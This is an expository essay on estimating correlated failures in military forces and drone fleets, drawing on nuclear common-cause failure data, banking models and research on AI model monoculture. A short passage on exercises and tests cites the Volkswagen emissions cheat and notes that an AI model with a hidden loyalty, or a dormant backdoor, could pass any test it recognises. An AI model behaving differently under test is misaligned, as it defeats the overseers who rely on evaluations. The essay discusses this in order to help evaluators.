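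Mixed fleets cost more to test, because a budget that covered one program thoroughly has to cover several. If splitting the budget among four suppliers doubled each one's chance of failure, the fleet would lose twice as many drones on average. The programs also have to operate safely together. Reuters reported in Dawn that in another Navy test in 2025, a boat from Saronic and one from its rival BlackSea collided after one had stalled, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Two identical boats might also have collided, but engineers would have had to predict the behaviour of only one program.

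Some buyers will reasonably decide that variety isn't worth the price. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage because it is cheap and available everywhere. Ukraine's drone commander, however, called for more varied means of communication after a wartime outage affected his own forces, according to the version of the Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

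### Updating a few machines first

A staged update goes to a small part of the fleet first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 drones, and one update in 100 contains a fault that disables every drone it reaches. If the operators send each update to all the drones at once, they lose the whole fleet once in 100 updates. If they send it to 50 drones first, and notice a fault in that group 90% of the time, they lose the whole fleet once in 1,000 updates. The average loss falls from ten drones per update to about 1.5.

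Testing a repair on 50 drones first delays it for the other 950. If an enemy is already exploiting the flaw, those 950 remain vulnerable during the test.

Staging also works only for faults that appear during the trial. The F-22's software could have run for months on jets in Virginia without anyone learning that it failed at the International Date Line. A backdoor is even harder to catch, because its author wants it to stay inactive until the whole fleet has it. For these faults, the 90% in the example could be close to zero, and operators might trust the update more because the trial found nothing wrong.

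### More than one key

Giving each group of drones its own command key limits the damage from one stolen key. The tradeoff is the same as for suppliers, because more keys can be stolen but each controls fewer drones. This protection fails if one office keeps all the keys or if one company can update every drone. Whoever controls the software can change which keys it accepts, so the authority to update every drone lets its holder take command of the whole fleet.

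Another arrangement requires two keys, held by different people, for any dangerous order. This helps most when the theft of one key doesn't make the theft of the other more likely. But genuine orders also need both key holders. If each is independently out of reach 5% of the time, the share of genuine orders that fail rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

After the drone boat accident, the Navy's boats got a physical button to prevent a repeat. A remote message can be copied to a thousand boats as easily as to one, but someone must be beside each boat to press its button. The button makes a mass release much harder to cause by accident or theft, but it also slows the launch of a large fleet when the order is real.

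## Estimating correlation when failures are rare

Suppose a fort's sentries have p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, so that a shared cause puts all of them to sleep on average once in 1,000 nights. The chance that this doesn't happen in the first 100 nights is 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). If it doesn't, the commander's log will contain only scattered lapses by individuals, and the obvious estimate of β will be zero.

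The log gives a good estimate of the rate of individual lapses but hardly constrains β. With 100 sentries, 100 nights produce about 90 individual lapses, which puts the individual rate at 0.9%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. But even if a shared cause struck on 3% of nights, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that it never struck in 100 nights, so the log is compatible with any β from 0 to about 0.77.

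If n demands pass without a total failure, we can rule out only total-failure probabilities above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that total failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 demands without one. At one demand a night, that is more than eight years, whether the fort has ten sentries or 10,000. This gives only an upper limit, and estimating the probability to within about a factor of two requires around ten total failures, which would take about 27 years to observe if they happened once every 1,000 nights on average.

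### Nights, not sentries

More sentries don't help because, on any one night, the stew is either drugged or it isn't. Once the commander sees a few sentries awake after supper, checking the others adds no information about the stew.

Extra members do help reveal correlation if joint failures are usually partial. In the beta-binomial model with the same p and a correlation of 0.1, more than 50 members of a force of 1,000 fail on 6% of demands. A hundred nights would probably include several such nights, which independent sentries would practically never produce. The commander would soon know that the lapses were correlated, but not how bad the worst night could be. The threshold model predicts nearly as many of these nights but more disasters, and a hundred nights are too few to show which model is right.

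The definition of a demand differs between people and software. For a fault with a shared trigger, one raid flown by 1,000 drones together is a single demand, while 1,000 raids in different places and seasons are close to 1,000 separate tests of one program. Evidence about software faults can therefore accumulate quickly, but separate flights don't measure how often the whole fleet would meet a trigger at the same moment.

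How inspectors schedule tests also affects the estimate. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) compares testing a whole group at once with testing one unit at a time and checking the others only if it fails. When a sergeant tests two guards in turn, each round gives him two chances to find a problem they share but only one to find a problem that either has alone, so shared problems will look about twice as common as they are unless he corrects for the schedule. For pairs of emergency diesel generators that fail to start, the correction lowers the share of joint failures in the data from 0.68% to 0.34%.

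### Fractions of a failure

Most shared failures are partial or ambiguous, so discarding them would leave very little data. Nuclear analysts instead record each one as an impact vector, a list of fractions such as the 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 in the earlier example of three worn components. They score each component's deterioration from 0 to 1 and adjust for how close together the failures came and how likely they were to share a cause.

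Degonish lists a 2008 event in which one of five diesel generators failed completely after poor maintenance. Analysts scored each of the other four as 0.1 of a failure. Treating those scores as probabilities gives a 29% chance that exactly two of the five had failed and a 0.01% chance that all five had. To apply the event to a plant with only two generators, analysts calculate what would have happened if two of the five had been the whole group, which gives 0.046 of a joint failure. Scoring the other four at 0.5 instead of 0.1 would have given 0.35, nearly eight times as much. No instrument can distinguish 0.1 of a failure from 0.5, and scoring a drowsy sentry would be at least as hard.

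Scaling up to a larger group takes a stronger assumption. If both members of a pair fail, the analyst has to assume a chance that a third would have failed too, had there been one, and then a fourth. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) illustrates how much the estimate depends on this chance. If it is 0.8, the failure of a pair counts as 0.64 of a failure of all four, but if it is 0.2, the failure counts as only 0.04. For a group of 100 sentries, the same incident counts as about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a failure of all 100 if the chance is 0.8, and about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ if it is 0.5.

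This assumption may have had a large effect on official figures. In the estimates from 1980–1995 data, 0.9% of failure events in groups of eight disabled all eight components. The 2003 update put the figure at 0.014%, about 65 times lower, while the figure for pairs fell by only a third. Newer data may explain part of the drop, but the update also cut the recommended maximum for each further failure from 0.85 to 0.5. Over six further components, that change alone can lower the result by a factor of 24.

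Lethal shocks need no such scaling, because they would have disabled a group of any size. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) tests counting lethal shocks separately. This made no difference to the estimates for pairs, raised those for groups of three or four by perhaps 20–40%, and changed those for larger groups by up to several orders of magnitude. The pump data contained only one lethal shock. An estimate for a battalion could similarly depend almost entirely on how one incident was classified.

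### How much comes from the prior

Analysts combine sparse data with a prior taken from other equipment. For alpha factors they use a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary past events. If the prior contains a_k imaginary events that disabled k members, and the analyst then records n_k real ones, the updated average is

α_k = (a_k + n_k) / (a_1 + … + a_m + n_1 + … + n_m)

The general American prior for pairs has a_1 = 22.4 and a_2 = 0.469. An analyst who uses it starts as if he had already seen about 22 single failures and about half a joint failure.

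The table uses an invented log of every failure for two guards who share a post. It shows the estimated fraction of failure events that involve both guards, under three of the priors that Zhang and colleagues list.

| Prior taken from | Before any data | 20 events, none joint | 20 events, one joint | 200 events, ten joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generators | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
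| All equipment | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Strainers | 9.7% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 5.1% |

After 20 events, of which one was joint, the choice of prior still changes the estimate threefold. After 200 events it matters much less, but two guards who each fail on 1% of nights would take about 27 years to produce that many. There is also a lot of uncertainty around the averages. With the general prior and 20 events, none of them joint, the estimate is 1.1% and the 90% range runs from about 0.003% to 4%.

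Updates on real data show the same pattern. For diesel generators that fail to start, Degonish reports one joint failure and about 145 single ones. The joint share is 0.68% from the data alone, and the general prior raises it to 0.87%. For generators that start but fail to take up their load, the impact vectors add up to only 0.17 of a joint failure, and the prior triples the estimate from 0.10% to 0.32%.

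Sometimes a published estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. Only five American reactors of one main type have two or more steam-driven pumps in their backup feedwater systems. Ma and Kvarfordt note that the data for these pumps from 2006 to 2020 contain no joint failures and at most one single failure, so the printed values are the same as the prior or close to it. The software can also use the wrong prior. Ma and colleagues found that several updates of the American estimates printed one prior while the software used an older one, which put the joint share for pairs at 4.1% instead of 2.6%.

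Nobody has published a prior for guards. An analyst could argue for using the one for strainers, because strainers sit in the same water much as guards stand in the same weather, but that argument rests on analogy rather than measurement. The Union Army's records would be a better starting point for desertion, although they cover whole terms of service in the 1860s rather than single demands.

### A shrinking record

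The American nuclear database is probably the best record of joint failure in any field, but its data are becoming sparser. The figures below come from a 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues that compared causal and component-specific estimates.

| Years | Common-cause events per year | Complete ones per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
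| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Joint failures fell tenfold, but β may have fallen less, because it is a ratio and individual failures may have become rarer too. Having fewer joint failures also makes β harder to estimate. Idaho National Laboratory planned to produce estimates from 2011–2025 data during 2026, but it seems not to have published them by early December. If events continued at the 2017–2020 rate, the 2011–2025 data would contain about 90 events, compared with about 155 in the 2006–2020 data.

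Analysts have moved the start of the data from 1980 to 1985, then to 1991, 1997 and 2006, even though an earlier start would keep more events. They did so largely because older plants had more joint failures and no longer represent the current ones. An army has the same choice between a long record of a force that no longer exists and a short record of its present force.

Another way to get more data is to pool records from several countries. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2,197 events from nine countries, covering 209,430 group-years, where a group-year is one set of similar components watched for one year. Each group averaged about one event per century and one complete failure per 1,200 years, so a single plant's history provides little information. But the countries differ in design, maintenance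 and what they require plants to report, and the ICDE project found that some of its data sets mixed groups with clearly different failure rates.

The database has only ten events for digital control equipment, in 59 group-years, but five of them were complete failures, compared with 8% of events for all equipment. If digital equipment had the same 8% rate, five or more complete failures would occur in only about one of every 1,800 sets of ten events. This is some of the most direct evidence that digital equipment fails all at once more often than other equipment does. However, the sample is small, and countries that have just begun collecting events may have started with the most striking.

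American records of digital failures have a different weakness, which is that the cause is often missing. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) identified 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that probably involved digital equipment. Software played a part in 178 of them, and for 61% of those the cause is unknown. An analyst who doesn't know why one copy of a program failed can't tell whether the same cause would have made the other copies fail.

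The NRC report also describes a disagreement over whether this kind of failure can have a probability. Engineers generally hold that nobody can quantify a built-in fault, since it always causes a failure once triggered. Risk analysts estimate the probability anyway, from data, models or judgement. Both positions are reasonable, because a fault is certain to cause a failure when its trigger arrives, but the analyst doesn't know whether the fault exists or when the trigger will come.

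EPRI has proposed a blanket figure of 5% for the share of digital failures that could be common-cause, if the plant has followed EPRI's procedure for dealing with built-in errors. Using 5% for a drone fleet would be risky. Software was involved in 28% of the 636 events, and β would have been about 0.28 if each of those software faults had reached every copy at once.

### Methods from banking and software testing

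Banks have a similar problem with very safe borrowers, who may go years without a default. In 2005, Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed that a bank use the highest default probability that its record doesn't rule out. If none of 1,000 independent borrowers defaults in a year, that limit is 0.3% at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 1.1% in the one-factor threshold model with a hidden correlation of 0.12, which is roughly the lowest value that international banking rules assume for companies. It rises to about 12% with the hidden correlation of 0.46 from the earlier example of a force.

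Even if all 1,000 soldiers turn out for one alarm, their average failure rate could be as high as 12%, because the alarm may have come on a day when all of them were less likely than usual to fail. Testing ten times as many soldiers lowers this limit only to about 5%. The method is a fair way to treat a record with no failures, but it assumes a value for the correlation instead of estimating it.

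To estimate the correlation itself, banks can look at how much the default rate varies from year to year. In a large portfolio, or a large force,

ρ ≈ (variance of the failure rate between demands) / (p(1 − p))

Each year counts as one demand, however many loans the bank has made. Even if yearly default rates followed a bell curve, 20 years of data would leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate. In practice, a few very bad years account for most of the variance, so a bank whose records include no severe recession will underestimate the correlation, as will an army with only peacetime records.

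Software researchers, including Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood, developed conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst only needs to specify one or two beliefs he can defend, rather than a whole prior distribution. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose an inspector is 90% sure that a drone program contains no fault that could disable the whole fleet, and has no view about how often such a fault would do so if it existed. After n demands without a total failure, the worst-case probability of one on the next demand is about 0.04/n, so forty clean demands bring it below 1 in 1,000. If he is only 50% sure, it takes about 280. Both numbers are far below 3,000, partly because they concern an average and not a 95% limit, but mostly because they rely on the inspector's prior confidence. Whether that confidence is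 justified depends on how he examined the code.

The method suits programs better than people. A given fault is either in the code or not, and a mathematical proof can sometimes show that it isn't. No inspection could justify believing that a garrison has no breaking point, since hunger or bombardment will eventually disable any human force. But a software update can introduce a new fault into every drone overnight, whereas a garrison usually replaces its soldiers a few at a time. Evidence about the old version of the software may therefore no longer apply after an update.

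### Near misses

About four in five events in the ICDE database involved fewer than two complete failures. Including them gives analysts five times as many events to learn from. These events are useful for identifying which causes can affect several components, but less useful for estimating how often all the components will fail, because the estimate depends on the scores analysts give to partial damage.

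A force would have many more near misses than failures. A sentry might nod off for a minute, or a drone might lose its link and regain it. Soldiers have good reasons not to report nodding off, particularly if the punishment for sleeping on watch is severe. They may also keep quiet together, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did. Near-miss records would then understate the correlation most in the units where it was highest.

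Software-driven forces should have better near-miss data than human forces, because drones can log every lost link automatically. But engineers still have to decide in advance what to log. If a drone misclassifies a scene with complete confidence, the error will go unnoticed unless someone checks the software's output.

### Exercises and stress tests

Exercises produce evidence faster because the organisers can supply the shared cause. Suppose that headquarters sends a forged order to 1,000 members, who can't confer, and 300 obey it. The estimated chance that a member obeys that forgery is 30%, give or take about three points. Testing more members makes this estimate more precise, because each responds separately once the cause has struck. In the shock model, such a test measures r, the chance that each member fails once a shock arrives. It can't measure how often shocks arrive, and its result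 may not hold for other forgeries, since a better one might fool 800 members.

A stress test makes conditions harsher than usual until members start to fail. An army could keep sentries awake for 40 hours, count how many fall asleep, and use the result to estimate failures on an ordinary night. That estimate requires a model of how failure depends on fatigue, and a wrong model can cause errors as large as those from extrapolating from a pair to a battalion.

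Software can be tested far more often than soldiers can. Each of the 48 programs that coding agents wrote for the missile-launch problem ran on a million inputs, more than any army could give its soldiers. A million simulated demands without a total failure would put the upper limit on the probability of total failure at about 3 in a million, but only for conditions that the simulator includes.

All of this assumes that members behave in a test as they would in a real emergency. The assumption is fairly safe for plain software errors, since a program given the same inputs in the same state will usually make the same mistake. But people tend to try harder when they know they are being watched. Advance notice distorts the results further, as it did in the mock attacks at Y-12.

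Software can also be designed to behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. American regulators said some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Testing more of the cars in the same laboratory would not have revealed the problem, because every copy passed. An AI model with a hidden loyalty could likewise pass any test it could recognise.

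If members recognise nine tests in ten and behave perfectly in those, 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the upper limit on the probability of total failure rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The inspector usually doesn't know how many tests the members recognised, so he can't make this correction with any confidence.

Loyalty is especially hard to test in people. To find out whether guards would refuse to fire on a crowd, a commander would have to give an order they believed was real, with a crowd they believed was in danger. Engineers can run the equivalent test on software by simulating the scene, then resetting the program and trying a different scene. Once an army has staged one false order, its soldiers will suspect the next, and if that order is genuine, their suspicion could make many of them fail together.

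## Separating shared flaws from shared circumstances

Even a perfect estimate of how often members fail together doesn't show why they do, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

### Three explanations for one table

Suppose two guards stand at a fort's north gate every night and two at its south gate. Each guard fails on 20% of nights, but the guards at the north gate fail together more often. (All the numbers are invented.)

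| Guards who fail | North gate, nights | South gate, nights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 64 |
| One | 24 | 32 |
| Both | 8 | 4 |

The south gate's record is exactly what independence predicts. At the north gate both guards fail twice as often, which gives a correlation of 0.25. Each of these explanations predicts both columns exactly:

- The guards share a situation. Any guard fails 60% of the time in the dark and 10% of the time in the light, and any floodlight is out on 20% of nights. The two guards at the north gate share one floodlight, while those at the south gate have one each.
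- The guards share a disposition. A fifth of the garrison trained under a bad instructor and fails 60% of the time, and everyone else fails 10% of the time. The north gate always gets two guards who trained together, while the south gate gets two picked separately.
- The guards influence each other. At the north gate the second guard can see the first. He fails 40% of the time if the first has failed and 15% of the time if not. At the south gate neither can see the other.

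A commander would buy another floodlight, mix the pairs or build a wall between the guards, depending on which explanation he believed, and two of the three would achieve nothing.

A longer record wouldn't help, since all three explanations would fit 10,000 nights as well as they fit 100. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this an identification problem and distinguishes it from the uncertainty of small samples, which more data of the same kind can reduce.

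Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920), Greenwood and Yule asked whether repeated cases of disease in some households meant that those households were especially vulnerable. In *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, Feller noted that accident records have the same ambiguity as Pólya's urn, because some people may just be more accident-prone. He thought none of the distributions then in use could prove that events were contagious.

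### Allowing for hard questions

Researchers who study AI models have run into the same problem. Kim and colleagues, whose results on shared wrong answers appear earlier, used a baseline in which models that get a question wrong pick among the wrong answers at random. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested what happens if the baseline also allows some questions to be harder than others. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.)

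Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs applies here too. Suppose two models each get every easy yes-or-no question right and 60% of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each scores 80%. Even if neither affects the other, they agree on 76% of questions and are both wrong on 8%, the same rate as at the north gate. The rates expected from their scores alone would be 68% for agreement and 4% for both being wrong.

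In the new baseline, the chance that model j gets item i right is

P(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how much ability matters for it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jo and colleagues fitted this formula to the results, subtracted the predictions, and measured the correlation between models in what was left. They did this for 72 models on 14,042 questions and for 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. When they treated all items as equally easy, the remaining correlations were strongly positive. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

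The analysis treats each possible answer as a separate item, so a wrong answer that many models choose counts as a hard item. But they might choose it because they all learned from similar data, in which case the baseline has classified a shared flaw as a hard question.

For an armed force, the equivalents of questions are alarms, scenes and orders. Suppose half of a fleet's demands are easy, and on the other half each drone fails 40% of the time, independently of the rest. Once an analyst allows for the difficulty of each demand, no correlation between the drones' failures remains. A fleet of 1,000 would still lose about 400 drones on every hard demand. If the drones instead failed independently 20% of the time on every demand, the fleet would hardly ever lose more than 250.

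So a planner who wants to know how many drones can fail at once should use the raw correlation, which is 0.25 here. The adjusted correlation is more useful for choosing a remedy. If it is near zero, better cameras might reduce joint failures, but replacing some of the drones with others that are more likely to fail in the same scenes won't.

### Enough hidden variables can explain anything

Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint failure can be written as independent failures, given enough hidden variables. The proof uses the outcome itself as the hidden variable. At the north gate, this variable would have four values: neither guard fails (68%), only the first does (12%), only the second does (12%), or both do (8%). Given its value, each guard's chance of failing is 0 or 1, and events with those probabilities are mathematically independent. A group of m members needs at most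 2^m values, or 1,024 for ten guards.

That choice of variable is a mathematical trick, but more natural variables have a similar effect. When Jo and colleagues let models differ along more and more dimensions of ability, the leftover correlations moved towards zero in both data sets.

A military board of inquiry could make the same mistake. If it is free to name a new circumstance for every night when several guards fail, such as a rumour, a moonless sky or a heavy meal, it can always conclude that the guards had no common flaw and did not influence each other. This wouldn't show that the circumstances mattered or make the next joint failure any less likely. The board couldn't predict that failure if it chose its explanations only afterwards.

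It is better to decide which circumstances count before looking at who failed, and to record them on nights without failures too. Jo and colleagues similarly advise analysts to choose baselines on theoretical grounds and check whether their conclusions hold under several reasonable ones.

### When every member is alike

Correlation is hardest to detect when all the members in a study are alike. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only the forests, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added other types of model. The same happened when they started with only OpenAI's language models and then added other companies' models.

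The analysis has to infer how hard a question is from the results, so a question that all the models in a study miss looks hard. The analysis can identify a weakness those models share only if a different model gets the question right.

Suppose an army tests 1,000 identical drones on 100 scenes, and all of them fail on the same ten, which show vehicles in snow. From these results alone, an analyst would conclude that ten scenes were impossible, 90 were easy, and the failures had no other common cause. If drones of another make recognise nine of the ten vehicles, snow alone no longer explains the failures. That doesn't prove the software is at fault, because the other drones might have better cameras.

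If drones run exact copies of a model, an engineer can establish that they share a disposition by comparing their files, without any statistics. A shared disposition is harder to establish in differently branded models trained on similar data, and in soldiers. If a whole regiment misreads an order, its officers may call the order confusing until another regiment follows it without trouble.

The way failures cluster can also help separate shared flaws from shared circumstances. Among the 451 models, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than the types of question. They took this as evidence of real similarity between models. In an army, failures that cluster by training depot rather than by type of task would similarly suggest a shared disposition. The 72 models differed mainly in overall ability, so Jo and colleagues could not tell whether those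 models were independent or all alike.

### The reflection problem

Mutual influence has its own identification problem. Manski compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch indefinitely without learning whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

The mathematics is in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Suppose a soldier's chance of deserting is the sum of a part due to his own circumstances and a fraction b of his company's desertion rate. Averaging over the company gives

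company's rate = (average part due to own circumstances) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.5, influence doubles the desertion rate. But anyone who sees only the company's rate can't tell whether influence doubled it or the men's circumstances were twice as bad.

The table compares three hypothetical explanations for desertion in a company with unpaid wages. If each man decides independently, every month without pay adds four percentage points to his chance of deserting. If the men copy one another, each unpaid month adds two points, and half the company's desertion rate is added to that. If they resent how the army treats their comrades, each of a man's own unpaid months adds two points, and so does each month in the company's average number of unpaid months. The last column assumes that some form of relief halves the effect of a man's own unpaid wages and leaves everything else the same.

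| Explanation | All unpaid for 3 months | Half unpaid: the unpaid men | Half unpaid: the paid men | All unpaid, with relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men act alone | 12% | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| Men copy others | 12% | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| Men resent how comrades are treated | 12% | 9% | 3% | 9% |

A soldier may desert because he is unpaid, because his comrades desert, or because his comrades are unpaid. If the army always pays either everyone in a company or no one, desertion records cannot separate these three causes. If it pays half the men, the records show whether comrades matter, but not whether men respond to their comrades' desertions or to their comrades' missing pay. The difference affects what a remedy achieves, because relief also prevents copied desertions but does not remove resentment over how comrades are treated.

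In *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008) surveyed 2,060 graduates of the three main US military academies. They estimated that each additional student who had cheated in high school led 0.33 to 0.47 others to cheat at the academy, and that each additional academy cheater led 0.61 to 0.75 others to do so. The second range implies that influence multiplies cheating by between 2.6 and 4, and their own estimate was about three. But they had to use separate models, one assuming that only classmates' past behaviour mattered and the other that only their current behaviour did. They thought both probably mattered, but could not separate the two effects.

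A researcher also has to know whom people follow, which Manski shows can't be learned from behaviour alone. The missile officers at Malmstrom passed answers around by phone and among friends, so a list of who served on which crew could have missed the groups that shared them. But people can't follow behaviour they don't know about, so a commander can rule out influence between posts that have no contact.

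Shalizi and Thomas (2010) argue in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers generally can't separate influence between friends from the similarity that made them friends without making strong assumptions or knowing the relevant traits. Two soldiers who desert together may have become friends because they both hated the army. Friends also tend to share surroundings, according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017).

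The order in which soldiers leave does not prove that some persuaded others, since some may take longer to act on the same bad news. Manski concludes that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. Deserters' accounts may be unreliable, because a man facing punishment has a reason to say that others persuaded him to leave.

Influence is easier to test in machines. An engineer can replay a recorded mission in simulation with the communication links cut and see whether the drones still fail together.

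### Biases in human and machine records

Records of people and records of machines leave out different things, which also makes the two harder to compare. The table gives the likely direction of each bias.

| Source of bias | Estimates for people | Estimates for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human records come from crises, machine records from tests | Too high | Too low, unless the tests favour hard cases |
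| Nobody assigns members at random | Influence too high | Too low if the best machines get the hardest missions |
| Disloyalty stays hidden until it is safe to show | Too low, then sudden | Too low until a trigger arrives |
| People record failures more often than quiet compliance | Joint failure too high | Small effect in automatic logs, too high in news reports |

Comparing a human force's record in crises with a machine force's record in tests can make two equally reliable forces look very different. Suppose both behave like the north gate under the floodlight explanation, so that each pair fails together on 8% of nights. If historians write only about dark nights, they will find that the people fail together 36% of the time (0.6²). If engineers test the machines only in good light, they will find a rate of 1% (0.1²). The people then appear 36 times as likely to fail together as the machines.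 Neither record shows any correlation, because the guards fail independently once the light is fixed. A crisis record can therefore overstate how often people fail together and still understate ρ.

Armies seldom assign recruits to units at random. Men from one town often enlist together, as many Union soldiers did, so a researcher may mistake what they already had in common for their influence on one another. The overall rate of joint failure is still correct for units formed this way, but it is probably too high for units formed at random.

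Hidden disloyalty makes estimates too low for a long time, and its sudden appearance can then mislead analysts about the cause. If 300 of 1,000 guards favour a coup but will act only when it looks safe, the record may contain no cases of disloyalty for 20 years and then 300 in a day. Anyone studying that day might conclude that the guards had persuaded one another, when they might have held the same view all along.

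The record of refusals is incomplete too, because most soldiers never receive an unlawful order. Manski recommends first working out what follows from the data without assumptions about the missing cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 guards have received such an order and 20 refused. The share of all 1,000 who would refuse is then between 2% and 92%, depending on what the other 900 would do. Estimating 20% requires assuming that the 100 were typical. If the commander gave the order to the guards he trusted most to obey, 20% is probably too low.

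Records that over-represent failures have the opposite effect. Suppose a chronicler records every night when both guards at the north gate fail, half the nights when only one does, and a tenth of the nights when neither does. Both guards will fail on about 30% of the nights in his record, but on only 8% of all nights.

Some individual failures never reach the records. Carrell and colleagues compared their survey with records from one academy and found about one honor board hearing for every three students who admitted cheating. They surveyed only graduates, so they also missed anyone the academies had expelled. Such records undercount individual misconduct, while histories of mutinies make collective misconduct look too common.

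The first and last biases in the table tend to make people look more prone to joint failure than machines. Hidden disloyalty makes both people and machines look safer than they are. Nobody has measured any of these effects well enough to correct for them.

### Changing one thing at a time

A commander who couldn't explain the north gate's record could still learn the cause by experiment. The table shows how many nights in 100 both guards would fail after each change.

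| Change at the north gate | If the cause is the floodlight | If the cause is training | If the cause is influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One floodlight for each guard | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Guards picked by lot | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| A wall between the guards | 8 | 8 | 4 |

An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4% would require about 550 nights under each arrangement. With several causes, each change would remove only part of the excess.

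Random assignment to units is the most practical of these experiments for people, and armies sometimes do it without intending an experiment. In *Peer Effects and Marriage Formation*, Baker and Carter (2024) used US Army records from 2001 to 2018, when junior soldiers' first unit assignments were effectively random once researchers allowed for certain known factors. They studied marriage, but the same design could work for desertion or misconduct.

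Murphy (2019), in *Does Increased Exposure to Peers with Adverse Characteristics Reduce Workplace Performance?*, studied misconduct in the US Army when it was admitting many recruits with criminal convictions that would normally have kept them out. Soldiers whom the Army randomly placed with more of these recruits were more likely to commit major misconduct themselves, often in the same month as one of the recruits.

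Because soldiers were assigned to units at random, their choice of friends can't explain this result. The makeup of a unit therefore affects its members' conduct. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that soldiers respond to what their peers do as well as to who those peers are. A lax sergeant or a bad month could affect everyone in a unit, and random assignment doesn't control for what happens after soldiers arrive.

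Results from randomly assigned units may also not apply to deliberately designed ones. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used data on randomly assigned groups at the US Air Force Academy to design groups that were expected to help the weakest students. Those students did worse than similar students outside the designed groups, and they avoided the classmates who were supposed to help them. An army that mixed loyal and doubtful soldiers by formula could also get worse results than it expected, because the two kinds of soldiers might avoid each other.

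For machines, staggered updates can be an experiment as well as a precaution. The operator installs a new version on a randomly chosen half of the fleet and sends both halves on the same missions. If 300 of 500 drones running the old version fail on a snowy raid but only 20 of 500 running the new one do, the difference between versions caused most of the failures. If about 300 fail in each half, the operator learns much less, because the cause could be the snow or code that both versions share.

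The drones that get the update first have to be chosen at random. If the ones at headquarters go first, better maintenance there might explain why they fail less. The two halves also have to operate separately, since a failing drone could overload a network that both use. As with any staged update, the comparison will miss a fault that isn't triggered while it runs.

Engineers can also train an AI model several times on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance during training from errors caused by gaps in the data. If the retrained models fail on different scenes, chance during training is the likely cause, and a fleet running a mix of them would fail together less often than a fleet running only one. If they all fail on the same scenes, the cause could be the data, the training method or the scenes themselves.

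Retraining a model on the same data can't fill a gap in that data. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a vehicle in snow, and a model can recognise such vehicles only if it has seen at least one. A set of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, and then no model trained on it can recognise vehicles in snow. If three models each train on a separate set of 1,000, the chance that all three have this flaw falls to 5%.

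Giving people and drones the same task keeps the difficulty of each demand the same for both. An army could have 20 sentries and 20 drones watch the same 100 attempts to approach a fort. If nearly all the drones miss the same ten intruders while most of the sentries see them, the drones share some weakness. If both groups miss them, the circumstances are a more likely cause. This applies the lesson from Jo and colleagues that a varied group makes a shared flaw easier to see.

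The comparison wouldn't show whether the drones' weakness was in their software or their cameras, unless some drones had the same cameras but different software. The sentries and drones also couldn't exchange warnings during the test, although they probably would in service. The comparison would measure errors, not loyalty, because drones have no equivalent of a grievance over unpaid wages.
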